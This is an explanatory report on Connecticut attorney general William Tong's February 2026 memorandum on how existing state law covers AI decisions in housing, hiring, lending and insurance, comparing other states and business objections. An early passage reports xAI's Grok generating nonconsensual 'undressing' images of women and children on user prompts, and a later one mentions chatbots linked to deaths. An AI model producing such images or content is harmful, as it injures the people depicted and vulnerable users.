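# Connecticut's attorney general on how existing state law applies to AI: the February 2026 memorandum

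## What the memorandum is and what legal force it has

On February 25, 2026, William Tong, the attorney general of Connecticut, issued an 11-page memorandum on how the state's existing laws apply to artificial intelligence (AI). It covers civil rights, privacy and data security, consumer protection, and antitrust. Tong holds that a business is as responsible for a decision it makes with AI as for one an employee makes unaided. Such decisions can determine who gets an apartment, a job or a loan, and whether an insurer pays a claim. Connecticut had no general AI statute at the time. Legislators had twice failed to pass one, according to The Daily Campus' *CT Attorney General Issues Warning* (2026), while Senate Democrats and Governor Ned Lamont's administration disagreed over how strict it should be.

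Tong addressed the memorandum to "State Officials, Agencies and Concerned Parties", according to *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026) on Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In that day's press release, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also presents it as guidance for consumers on their rights and for businesses on running AI systems responsibly. The release reproduces the memorandum's opening and closing passages. Most of the detail about the rest comes from law firm summaries, which agree on the main points.

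The first harm Tong names is the spread of nonconsensual sexual abuse images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Users had been prompting Grok to "undress" women and children. *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026), an announcement from his office, says that on January 23 Tong led a group of 35 attorneys general in demanding that the company stop this. By then xAI had introduced limited measures that seemed to have reduced the number of such images, and the attorneys general wanted assurance that the measures worked and would last.

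It is an odd example for a memorandum about existing law, because the laws that address these images most directly are recent. Inside Investigator notes that Connecticut legislators had only the year before made it a crime to distribute AI-generated pornographic images of people without their consent. The federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images on request, became enforceable in May 2026. Tong also leaves criminal statutes out of the memorandum, though he adds that they could still matter to people and companies using AI. The privacy group EPIC highlights this point in *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026).

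After the opening, the memorandum covers civil rights law in hiring, healthcare, housing, insurance and lending. The next part covers the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA), which gives residents rights over personal data and puts duties on businesses that hold it, along with two other laws on safeguarding personal information and telling people about breaches. The consumer protection part is based on the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), which bans unfair or deceptive acts in trade or commerce. Tong's examples include false reviews and predictive pricing during emergencies, according to Orrick's *Connecticut attorney general releases guidance on application of state and federal laws* (2026). The last part covers the Connecticut Antitrust Act, which prohibits price fixing, bid rigging, market allocation and monopolization.

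Tong also points to enforcement actions his office had already taken over what he calls the misuse of algorithms. According to Privacy World, some concern design features that hook children and teenagers, and others concern monopolies in internet search, smartphones and event ticketing. The law firm Sheppard Mullin notes in *Connecticut's AI Advisory* (2026) that Oregon had already published similar guidance in December 2024, and New Jersey in January 2025.

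### Legal force

Connecticut's attorney general is an elected official and the state's chief civil lawyer. The office dates from 1897. *Statutory Responsibility*, the office's account of its role, says its two main jobs are to represent the public interest in civil matters involving the state and to act as legal counsel to all state agencies. The attorney general can sue and give legal advice but cannot make law. State prosecutors handle criminal cases, which probably explains why the memorandum leaves crimes aside.

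Tong states in the memorandum that it is "neither binding nor precedential", words that Sheppard Mullin quotes in *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI*. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association, the state's main business lobby, reads it the same way in *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026). A company therefore cannot violate the memorandum itself, only the statutes behind it, which already applied before it was issued. A landlord who follows the guidance exactly also has no defense if a court later reads the statute more strictly than Tong did.

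Statutes and regulations have more legal force than the memorandum. A statute is passed by the General Assembly and binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation also has the force of law, but an agency writes it, using authority granted by statute and after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. Tong did not use that procedure for the memorandum.

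The memorandum most closely resembles a formal opinion of the attorney general. Section 3-125 of the General Statutes, as published by the Connecticut General Assembly, requires the attorney general to answer questions of law from either house of the legislature, any of the legislative leaders it names, or the head of any executive department, board or commission. According to the notes to that section, the state's courts regard these opinions as deserving careful consideration and generally "highly persuasive", but not binding. The press release for the February memorandum mentions no question from a legislator or department head. For that reason, and because of its disclaimer, the memorandum should carry less weight in court than a formal opinion, though a judge could still find its reading of a statute convincing.

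The memorandum matters in practice because the attorney general's office, which issued it, also decides which companies to investigate. Privacy World therefore treats it as a hint about enforcement priorities and a compliance roadmap. State agencies have a further reason to pay attention to it, since the same office is their lawyer.

### Who enforces which law

Several state bodies share enforcement, so someone with a complaint about an AI system may have more than one place to take it. The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities (CHRO) handles individual discrimination complaints. A person who has filed one and obtained a release from the agency can then sue in Superior Court (Casemine, *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 46a-100*). The Department of Consumer Protection and the attorney general both enforce CUTPA. The Insurance Department regulates insurers. It has adopted a model bulletin on AI from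 the national association of insurance commissioners, and had earlier required insurers to certify their use of data, according to the Day Pitney lawyers Retersdorf, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2024).

| Enforcer | Laws | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Civil rights laws, through section 3-129g; CTDPA; CUTPA; Connecticut Antitrust Act | Investigates and sues in the state's name |
| CHRO | State antidiscrimination statutes | Takes and decides individual complaints |
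| Department of Consumer Protection | CUTPA | Demands records, compels testimony, enters business premises |
| Insurance Department | Insurance statutes and the department's AI bulletin | Supervises insurers and requires filings from them |
| Private plaintiffs | Antidiscrimination statutes, after a CHRO release; CUTPA, for a measurable loss of money or property; Connecticut Antitrust Act | Sue for their own losses |

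The table has no CTDPA entry for private plaintiffs because the act does not give individuals a right to sue, known as a private right of action. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

### Civil rights suits under section 3-129g

The attorney general's own power to act against discrimination comes from section 3-129g of the General Statutes, which the legislature created in *Public Act No. 21-128* (2021). The current text appears in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 35* (2026). The attorney general may investigate, join or bring a case whenever someone engages in "a practice or pattern of conduct" that deprives other people of rights under the constitutions or laws of Connecticut or the United States. The attorney general may also do so when someone interferes with those rights by threats, intimidation or coercion.

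The section requires the attorney general to show a practice or a pattern, so one bad decision is not enough. If a landlord turns away a single applicant for a bad reason, that applicant has to go to the CHRO or to court alone. Federal courts apply a similar phrase in employment law, which the US Supreme Court explained in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) as discrimination that is the company's standard operating procedure. Software may make this easier to show. If a landlord rejects everyone below a fixed score, every rejection follows from the same rule, which looks much more like a practice than one clerk's refusal does. A defendant could still argue that the rule violates nobody's rights.

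Tong notes in the memorandum that the Trump administration withdrew earlier federal guidance on AI, but that the Fair Housing Act, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (on employment) and the Americans with Disabilities Act remain in force, The Daily Campus reports. He cites section 3-129g as his authority to enforce federal antidiscrimination law, whatever federal agencies do.

If the attorney general wins a suit, the court can order the defendant to stop, declare the conduct unlawful and award damages to the people harmed. During an investigation, he can issue subpoenas and written questions, and he can settle by accepting a company's promise to discontinue the practice. If the company breaks that promise, the breach counts as initial proof of a violation in a later suit.

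Civil penalties are harder to get because they require clear and convincing evidence and apply only to interference with a constitutional right. Most claims about AI in hiring or lending rest on statutes and involve no threats, so a penalty under this provision looks unlikely. Penalties are also capped at $2,500 per violation, compared with $5,000 under CUTPA. Since January 1, 2026, the attorney general has been able to seek additional relief under section 46a-89(b) in housing and public accommodations cases, which helps with tenant screening but not with hiring or lending.

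Section 3-129g limits the attorney general in two other ways. He cannot sue while a matter involving the same parties and alleged facts is pending before the CHRO. He also cannot use the section against a state agency, or against state employees in their official capacity. Although the memorandum is addressed first to state officials and agencies, if one of them adopted a discriminatory AI tool, Tong could advise it to stop but could not sue it under section 3-129g.

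### Two kinds of discrimination, and where a score comes in

Section 3-129g does not define discrimination. The definition comes from whichever law a defendant has allegedly broken, and those laws draw on two ideas.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. A landlord who sets screening software to mark down applicants with Hispanic surnames is engaging in disparate treatment, even though a computer does the marking.

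Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. Suppose an employer's software discards every résumé with a gap of more than a year. It isn't programmed to consider sex, but it rejects more women than men because women more often leave work to care for children. If the gap has little to do with how well people do the job, the employer may have a disparate-impact problem even if it didn't intend to discriminate. Not every statute covers disparate impact, so whether such a practice is unlawful can depend on which statute applies.

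In either case the software seldom acts alone. A vendor supplies the AI tool, and a user (the landlord, employer, lender or insurer) relies on it. Typically the vendor's model takes information about a person, compares it with records of past cases and returns a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The user's response to the output varies widely by field.

A landlord sends an applicant's name, date of birth and income to a screening company, which matches them against credit files, eviction filings and criminal records. The company returns a score, or just "accept" or "decline". Either the landlord or the company sets the cutoff, and the leasing agent may see only the result.

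Hiring software may rank several hundred applicants by résumé or test performance. A recruiter reads from the top and stops after finding enough people to interview. The applicant in 300th place then loses the job, though no human looked at the application or decided against it.

Lenders use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. They tend to approve the safest applications, refuse the riskiest and pass the rest to a person. They can also use the estimate to set the interest rate. An insurer may use one score to set a policyholder's premium and another after a claim, if software estimates the damage or flags the claim as possible fraud. A fraud flag can delay payment during an investigation without denying the claim.

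Bias can enter at any of these steps. An eviction record may count cases that the tenant won. A cutoff may be higher than the business needs, and staff who could overrule a recommendation may never do so. The vendor controls some of these steps and the user controls the rest, so it is often hard to say who is responsible for a bad outcome.

### Timeline

- July 1, 2021: Section 3-129g takes effect.
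- December 2025: President Donald Trump warns states not to regulate AI. Six months later they were increasingly doing so anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).
- January 1, 2026: The attorney general gains additional remedies in housing and public accommodations cases.
- January 23, 2026: Tong and other attorneys general write to xAI about Grok.
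- February 25, 2026: Tong issues the memorandum. Lamont has a bill before the legislature with targeted safeguards for some AI systems, as Bordonaro (2026), in *AG Tong issues legal guidance on how Connecticut laws apply to AI*, reports.
- May 2026: Connecticut enacts Senate Bill 5, which contains the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (CART Act), and Senate Bill 4, on privacy and pricing.
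- July 1, 2026: Amendments to the CTDPA from 2025 take effect and bring many more businesses under it.
- September 23, 2026: Connecticut is among 26 states and territories whose attorneys general urge Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems, according to Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*.
- October 1, 2026: New consumer rights under the two May laws begin, as Tong's office had announced in *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026).
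- October 13, 2026: The public radio station WSHU reports that Tong's office has asked the state's utility regulator to review how utility companies use AI (Roman (2026), in *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*).
- December 2026: Data brokers have until January 1, 2027 to register with the Department of Consumer Protection.

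## The attorney general's case that existing law already covers AI

Tong argues that existing law covers AI because of how legislatures wrote the statutes. Connecticut's civil rights laws, CUTPA and the Connecticut Antitrust Act are generally applicable laws, meaning that they prohibit certain conduct, and sometimes certain results, whatever technology a business uses.

None of these laws exempts a decision because software made it. A judge who excused a landlord because a program chose the tenants would be adding an exception that the legislature never wrote. A business therefore has the same duties after it adopts a new tool. Otherwise, an employer could escape its duty not to discriminate by buying a program, and employers that discriminate would have the most reason to buy one.

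The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar issue in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). It ruled against a power company that required workers to have a high school diploma or pass two standard aptitude tests to get its better jobs. The requirements kept out Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. The company was responsible for using the tests even though outside firms had written them.

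Lisa Monaco, deputy US attorney general under President Biden, made the same argument about federal law in a speech at Oxford. According to the law firm Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), Monaco said that discrimination, price fixing and identity theft still count as such when people use AI to commit them.

This reasoning is hard to fault, but it shows only that the statutes apply to AI, not that they are adequate. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of a claim, and some elements, such as intent or an agreement between competitors, can be difficult to prove when software makes the decisions. A law against discrimination also doesn't necessarily require a landlord to test a screening tool or tell a rejected applicant how it works.

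Tong also sees a need for new laws. A week before the memorandum, he testified to the legislature in favor of a bill he had proposed with Lamont to stop social media companies from exposing minors to addictive algorithms without parental consent (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2026). The AI bill that the legislature passed that spring included language his office had supported, according to the office's *Statement on Final Passage of Legislation to Combat Youth Social Media Addiction*.

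### One decision, four possible claims

If Tong is right, a complaint about an AI system will usually look like an ordinary complaint. Buchalter reads the memorandum as a guide to how a state would write such a complaint, and describes claims for discrimination, privacy violations, deception and restraint of trade. A rental application can show how these claims differ. Suppose a Hartford landlord buys screening scores for applicants and rejects everyone below a cutoff, including a woman whose only negative record is an eviction case she won.

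| Claim | Facts that would support it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, under civil rights law | The score counts eviction cases that tenants won, and Black applicants miss the cutoff far more often than white applicants | The state needs data on many applicants, and the landlord can argue that the cutoff is justified |
| Privacy, under the CTDPA | The landlord or vendor profiled her without proper notice, or ignored her request to opt out | The act has exemptions, and she cannot sue under it herself |
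| Deception, under CUTPA | The vendor advertised the score as free of bias without testing it, or the landlord falsely promised that a person reviews every file | Someone must have made a misleading claim or left out something important |
| Competition, under the Connecticut Antitrust Act | Competing landlords use shared software to coordinate their rents | The state must show that the landlords acted together |

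Rejecting one applicant is not an antitrust violation, even if the score was unfair, so the state would need separate evidence about rents to support the competition claim. The other three claims could all arise from the same rejection, and an attorney general could bring them together.

An attorney general might also choose a claim because it is easier to prove. Proving disparate impact takes records on hundreds of applicants and an argument over statistics, while proving that a vendor exaggerated may take little more than its brochure and its own test results. The deception claim is therefore tempting even when the real grievance is discrimination, but winning it might only make the vendor change its brochure, and the landlord could go on using the same score.

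### The same view in other states

Massachusetts had taken this position nearly two years earlier. Its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, published an advisory on April 16, 2024, that applied the state's consumer protection, civil rights and data privacy laws to AI. Oregon's attorney general followed on December 24, 2024, New Jersey's on January 9, 2025, and California's on January 13, 2025.

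New Jersey's guidance is the narrowest in scope but makes the strongest claim. It covers only the state's Law Against Discrimination, and holds that a business can violate that law by using an automated tool, even if it didn't intend to discriminate and another company developed the tool. The law firm summaries of Tong's memorandum include no such explicit statement about tools bought from a vendor. His general principle leads to much the same result for the business using the tool, but doesn't settle the vendor's legal obligations.

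In Massachusetts, Campbell took a similar position on discriminatory results and warned companies against overstating what their AI products can do. Oregon's guidance is stricter on one privacy point, because a company that wants to train AI on personal data it already holds must get fresh consent from the people concerned, not just rewrite its privacy notice.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories. The healthcare advisory warns insurers and providers that using AI to deny claims may be unlawful if this overrides doctors' judgments about necessary care. The general advisory covers competition law, as Tong's memorandum does. Alongside existing law, it also lists several AI statutes that California had just enacted, whereas Tong had no general AI statute to describe.

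### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

These states all had Democratic attorneys general, but the idea has support in both parties. In September 2024, Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, had already used an old statute against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas AI company. It sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were using it.

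Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the model makes up. Paxton's office alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals about the product's safety. The office relied on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. According to Buchalter, the office described the investigation as the first of its kind into generative AI in healthcare.

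The five-year settlement requires Pieces to explain what any such accuracy figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the claim. Pieces may not mislead customers about the product's accuracy, testing or training data, and must tell them about harmful uses or misuses that it knows or reasonably should know about. Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

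The case is good evidence that a state can act against an AI vendor without an AI statute, but weaker evidence about the decisions Tong's memorandum covers. Paxton's office challenged a number in an advertisement, which is very close to traditional false advertising, and the case settled without a judge ruling on the theory. Texas later enacted an AI statute in 2025.

### The cases behind the memorandum

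The best-known enforcement action that Tong cites in the memorandum is against Meta. The states alleged that the company designed Instagram to addict children and misled the public about its safety. Tong also cites monopoly cases against Google in internet search, Apple in smartphones, and Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster in event ticketing.

According to *Algorithmic Accountability* (2026), by the compliance software company Captain Compliance, Tong also refers to litigation over rent-pricing software and to warnings about AI election robocalls and scam advertising. The rent litigation includes Connecticut's suit against the software company RealPage. A court allowed that suit to continue in October 2026.

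None of these matters involves AI deciding whether a particular person gets a home, a job, a loan or an insurance payment. The Meta case is about product design, and the RealPage case is about the price of an apartment, whoever rents it. The monopoly cases support Tong's point least, because they mainly concern how a dominant company treated its rivals and customers, and a company could do most of what the states complained of without AI.

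Several of the cases have gone well for the states. In April 2026, Tong and 33 other attorneys general won a jury verdict that Live Nation and Ticketmaster had broken federal and state antitrust laws, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *2026 Press Releases*. The states began presenting their case against Meta in federal court on August 17. Nine days later, the office reported, Tong announced a $17.1 billion settlement that also requires new safety measures for children on Instagram and Facebook. The settlement resolved the claims of 51 attorneys general, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CT AG Focused on Privacy Announces 2 Settlements with Meta, TaxAct* (2026).

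The Meta settlement is the best support in this record for Tong's position. Instagram uses machine learning to choose what each user sees, and the states obtained a very large sum without a statute written for that technology. But their legal theory concerned addictive features and misleading statements, and would be of little use to someone denied a loan by a lender's model.

### What the office has done since February 2026

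Much of the office's technology work since the memorandum has concerned children. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office said it opened an investigation of the gaming platform Roblox in May after reports of child exploitation. It also announced that in September it began investigating MediaLab.AI, which owns the messaging app Kik, over weak age checks and content moderation. Although the company's name includes "AI", the announcement does not describe any decision made by AI.

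Chatbots are the part of this work that most clearly involves AI. In December 2025, Tong joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general who wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to demand safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The deaths they cited included a murder-suicide in Connecticut, according to *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). On October 14, 2026, Tong disclosed an investigation of the chatbot service Character.AI while joining other states in seeking consumer protections in its parent company's bankruptcy, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office.

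A day earlier, Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, had petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to review how utilities use AI. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* reports that the electricity and gas companies Eversource and Avangrid have spoken publicly about using AI, but that the extent of their use is unclear. The petitioners want every utility to list its AI systems, state the purpose of each and describe how much human oversight it gets. They also want a review of data security and past breaches, including those unrelated to AI.

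The proposed review would cover storm response, demand forecasting, the running of power plants and water systems, outside vendors and advanced meters. It would also cover "customer systems", which might include decisions about individual households. As an example of the risk, Tong and Coleman cite a California utility whose AI forecast put recent wildfires at a tenth of their actual size. They do not know whether any utility in the northeast used AI to predict the storm that hit the region the previous February.

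The petition asks a regulator to use powers it already has and does not accuse any utility of breaking the law. This request fits Tong's view that the state can act without an AI statute, but it also shows a practical weakness in that view. Tong's office does not know which AI systems the utilities run, even though the state supervises utilities closely. The office is likely to know even less about landlords and employers, who answer to no comparable regulator, and it may have no reason to subpoena them unless someone complains.

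Connecticut has no known enforcement action over an AI decision in housing, employment, credit or insurance. None appears in the attorney general's lists of press releases for most of the period from February to mid-October 2026. Those lists describe each release in only one sentence, and investigations can stay confidential for a long time, so one may be under way. The office would probably have announced a completed case, given how much it has said about AI.

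Some cases involve related subjects but are not substantively about AI. On February 9, the office used CUTPA to demand documents about poor conditions at Concierge Apartments, a 544-unit complex in Rocky Hill. By February 26, the day after the memorandum, the owner had agreed to provide tenants up to $5.1 million in relief. In September, Tong joined 40 other attorneys general in a $694 million settlement with the subprime car lender Credit Acceptance. The office's summary described cash and debt relief for borrowers and did not mention an algorithm.

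### Whether the memorandum is only a warning

Without a case of this kind, a skeptic can say that Tong has issued little more than a warning. The memorandum is not legally binding, and no Connecticut judge has ruled on how the state's disparate-impact rules apply to a vendor's score. A landlord's lawyer could reasonably advise that the risk of a suit is low.

Even a successful suit may not cost the business much. In August 2026, Tong appealed a state court decision that awarded no civil penalties under CUTPA against Indie Guns, a Florida seller of untraceable "ghost guns". He argues that the court misapplied the act. The case does not involve AI, but CUTPA is also the main statute for deceptive claims about AI, so a narrow reading of its penalties would weaken the act in those cases too.

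Guidance can change what companies do before anyone sues. It gives them notice, which can matter in court because CUTPA allows civil penalties for willful violations. A violation is willful if the business knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. After February 2026, a company that sells AI tools in Connecticut will find it harder to claim it didn't know CUTPA applied to it.

Within nine days of the memorandum, the law firm Buchalter published a checklist for companies using AI. It tells them to identify where their systems affect jobs, credit, housing or prices, and to check that people can actually opt out or have their data deleted. It also suggests imagining how a regulator's complaint would describe the system. A company that followed the checklist would probably find some of its problems early.

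There is no comparable evidence that a Connecticut landlord, employer, lender or insurer changed or dropped a tool because of the memorandum. Tong's office gets companies to change without suing them, but the clearest examples followed investigations of a particular company, which put much more pressure on a business than a memorandum addressed to everyone. In April 2026, for instance, the cosmetics chain Sephora adopted safeguards on marketing anti-aging products to children after the office investigated it, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office.

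In Massachusetts, about 15 months passed between Campbell's advisory and her July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest over an allegedly discriminatory AI underwriting model. Tong's memorandum was just over nine months old in early December 2026, so the lack of a Connecticut case is not yet strong evidence that he won't bring one.

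## The business case that existing law is enough

The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) responded to Tong's memorandum two days after he issued it. Chris Davis, its vice president for public policy, agreed that the state's existing laws "provide meaningful protections for both consumers and businesses" when companies use AI. Unlike Tong, CBIA went on to argue that further AI rules would overlap with these protections, and that the burden would fall on small employers that lack legal staff and spare money.

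Tong's memorandum supports the claim that existing law applies to AI, but not the conclusion that new rules are unnecessary. That conclusion depends on what new rules would cost and what they would add, and the memorandum doesn't settle either question.

CBIA has also changed its mind about which AI rules would overburden employers. In April 2025 it supported a Lamont bill that would have required some disclosures and clarified that AI cannot justify discrimination under existing law. CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025) says neither provision would burden employers excessively. A year later CBIA opposed the employment sections of Senate Bill 5, which require notices and state that using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) says that statement expands employers' liability. But if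 existing law already denies employers the defense, as CBIA accepted in 2025, restating it adds little liability. The notices do add to existing law, so the objection to them is easier to understand.

### The 2025 testimony

Business and technology groups made their fullest case at a February 2025 hearing on Senate Bill 2, a broad AI bill that later failed. The bill would have required companies to assess their systems for bias, manage the risks they found and explain decisions that went against people. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes the testimony.

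Several groups complained of duplicate duties. Three insurance associations pointed out that the Insurance Department already regulated their members closely and had issued its own bulletin on AI. A cable and telecommunications association objected to a new right to see the data behind a decision, saying it would conflict with rights already in the CTDPA. The insurers had the better argument for special treatment, since most landlords and employers have no such regulator.

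Others found the definitions too broad or unclear. Yale New Haven Health said the definitions would cover "practically every use of AI in healthcare". Workday, which sells hiring and personnel software, supported the bill's framework but feared that the bill's test for when a tool matters to a decision would cover low-risk products. The State Privacy and Security Coalition wanted the bill to classify a system as high-risk only if no human reviewed its decisions. That would be clearer, but an employer could avoid the law by having a recruiter glance at each ranking of applicants.

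On cost, CBIA and the Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce asked the committee to exempt small businesses. That request was narrower than CBIA's position in 2026, and it fits the cost argument better. If compliance is too expensive for a company with ten employees, that is a good reason to exempt that company but a weak reason to exempt a large employer with a legal department. An exemption would not fully solve the problem, because vendors could still pass their costs on to small customers. Small firms also disagreed about cost. Matthew Wallace, who runs the Connecticut software company VRSim, testified that the bill kept extra costs down by limiting required testing to bias.

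The Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that companies might leave the state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, feared that the bill would discourage competition and investment. He proposed giving developers wide latitude to release products and then holding them to "time-tested legal standards" if they harmed or discriminated against anyone. His proposal is the most complete version of the business case, and it depends on someone noticing the harm.

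Some opponents of broad AI bills accept that existing law may have gaps. In a 2024 letter to the speaker of Connecticut's House, the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that current laws "already cover many AI activities" and that lawmakers should fit any new policy to the risk (*U.S. Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2*).

### Lamont's narrower approach

Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, shared much of the business groups' concern. His economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, testified in 2025 that Senate Bill 2's antidiscrimination provisions were unnecessary and that regulating AI early was risky. O'Keefe preferred to strengthen existing rules and thought companies might leave Connecticut rather than comply. He cited past attempts to ban technologies, which had hurt the economies involved, although Senate Bill 2 would have regulated AI systems, not banned them.

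Lamont's own argument was mainly about the state's size. In a January 2026 interview reported in Hartford Business Journal's *Lamont proposes bill to protect kids from AI ‘chatbots’* (2026), he said he did not want all 50 states "doing their own thing", least of all one as small as Connecticut. The state has about 1% of the US population, and he feared that its own rules would keep developers and new services away. He wanted light federal standards or, failing that, joint action with other states. But he thought it made little sense for the federal government to do nothing while stopping states from acting, which set him apart from the Trump administration.

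The size argument is strongest against rules that would make a vendor redesign a national product. It is weaker against a rule requiring a Hartford landlord to tell applicants about a screening score, since the landlord can send the notice without any change to the software.

In February 2026 Lamont proposed Senate Bill 86, which had three parts:

- Operators of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, would have to recognize signs of distress, refer users to crisis services and remind them at least every two hours that they were not talking to a person.
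- State agencies would publish more data that developers could use to train AI.
- The economic development commissioner would plan a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could test products temporarily under fewer legal requirements.

Lamont said that protection from AI should "start with the kids". His bill had no rule requiring a business to tell job applicants or tenants that software had assessed them. Unions complained about this at the March hearing. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), the teachers' union AFT said that AI tools already affected hiring and scheduling, but that workers did not always understand or see how they worked.

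The Senate's broader bills had also moved toward Lamont's position. Senator Paul Cicarella told CT Mirror (2026) that the legislation had "changed drastically each year" and that legislators had deliberately limited its effect on businesses. Lamont signed one of the bills, Senate Bill 5, in May.

### Estimates of the cost

The business case depends on showing that AI rules are expensive, but most of the published cost figures are projections. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that complying with Senate Bill 2 would cost about $224 million in Connecticut. The committee's report gives this total but doesn't show how it was calculated.

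The most detailed study, *Unintended Costs*, is about a similar law in Colorado. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) wrote it for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that favors free enterprise. They used a regional economic model sold by REMI and calculated that the law would result in about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 across finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services.

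That figure depends on the assumption that the law would raise production costs in all six industries by 1%. The authors chose 1% partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small increase could do damage. The model can estimate the effects of a 1% increase, but not whether the law would cause one. The authors also largely left out the benefits to consumers.

Their estimate for AI developers starts from firmer evidence. Earlier research had found that venture capital deals in the European Union fell by at least 17% after its data protection law took effect, and that the average deal raised 39.6% less. Young and colleagues applied those declines to venture investment in Colorado and estimated a loss of 328 to 764 jobs in 2030. They then applied a cut of about 40% to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which raised the estimated loss to 30,359 jobs.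 The European finding about venture deals does not justify applying such a cut to the whole sector.

Young and colleagues' study for the Common Sense Institute illustrated what a 1% decline in productivity would do in Colorado. They took the 1% from a Florida study, which had itself assumed it. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, presents that assumption as the institute's projection of the Colorado law's effect, and calculates that a similar decline nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs.

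California's figures are more useful because they start with the work a business would have to do. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) explains how economists working for the state estimated the cost of a draft rule on automated decisions. They assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. Later years would cost 15% to 30% as much. The draft included a right to opt out of automated decisions, so a law that required only notices and explanations might cost less.

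The economists still relied on their own judgment for the hours. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, thinks their figures are too low, especially for small businesses that would have to hire contractors. He instead asked three chatbots to estimate the time, and their answers ranged from 80 to 730 hours. That range is mainly evidence that the cost is uncertain.

The state's later official estimate puts the total at $4.8 billion over ten years for about 52,000 businesses. For a small business, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates initial costs at $6,058 to $38,225 and continuing costs at $16,377 a year. Those amounts would be a serious expense for a small employer, but they also cover cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, so they overstate the cost of rules on automated decisions alone. In *Proposed Privacy Regulations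 Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), the business group CalChamber argued that the agency's earlier estimate was too low because it understated auditors' pay and left out companies based in other states.

### Colorado as a test

Colorado came closest to testing the business case. In 2024 it passed Senate Bill 24-205, which the Future of Privacy Forum says closely follows the framework of Connecticut's Senate Bill 2. The Colorado law covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and other services. Vendors and users had to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating. Users also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and tell people when AI was involved in a decision. A person who got an unfavorable decision could ask for an explanation, correct the data and appeal to a human.

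Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but immediately asked legislators to reconsider it. According to Littler's *Colorado’s Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden for Employers* (2024), he worried about complex compliance and a patchwork of state rules. He also objected that the law departed from the traditional focus on intentional discrimination. That objection was only partly right, because employers have been liable for some unintentional discrimination since *Griggs* in 1971, and the law's new element was a duty to take care before anyone had complained.

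The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. An attempt to amend it failed in the 2025 session, and that August Polis signed a bill delaying it to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, he signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including pressure from the Trump administration, and says a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the new version.

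| Requirement | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessments | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk management program | Yes | Dropped |
| Notice that an automated tool is in use | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Yes | Kept |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review of an unfavorable decision | Yes | Kept, where commercially reasonable |

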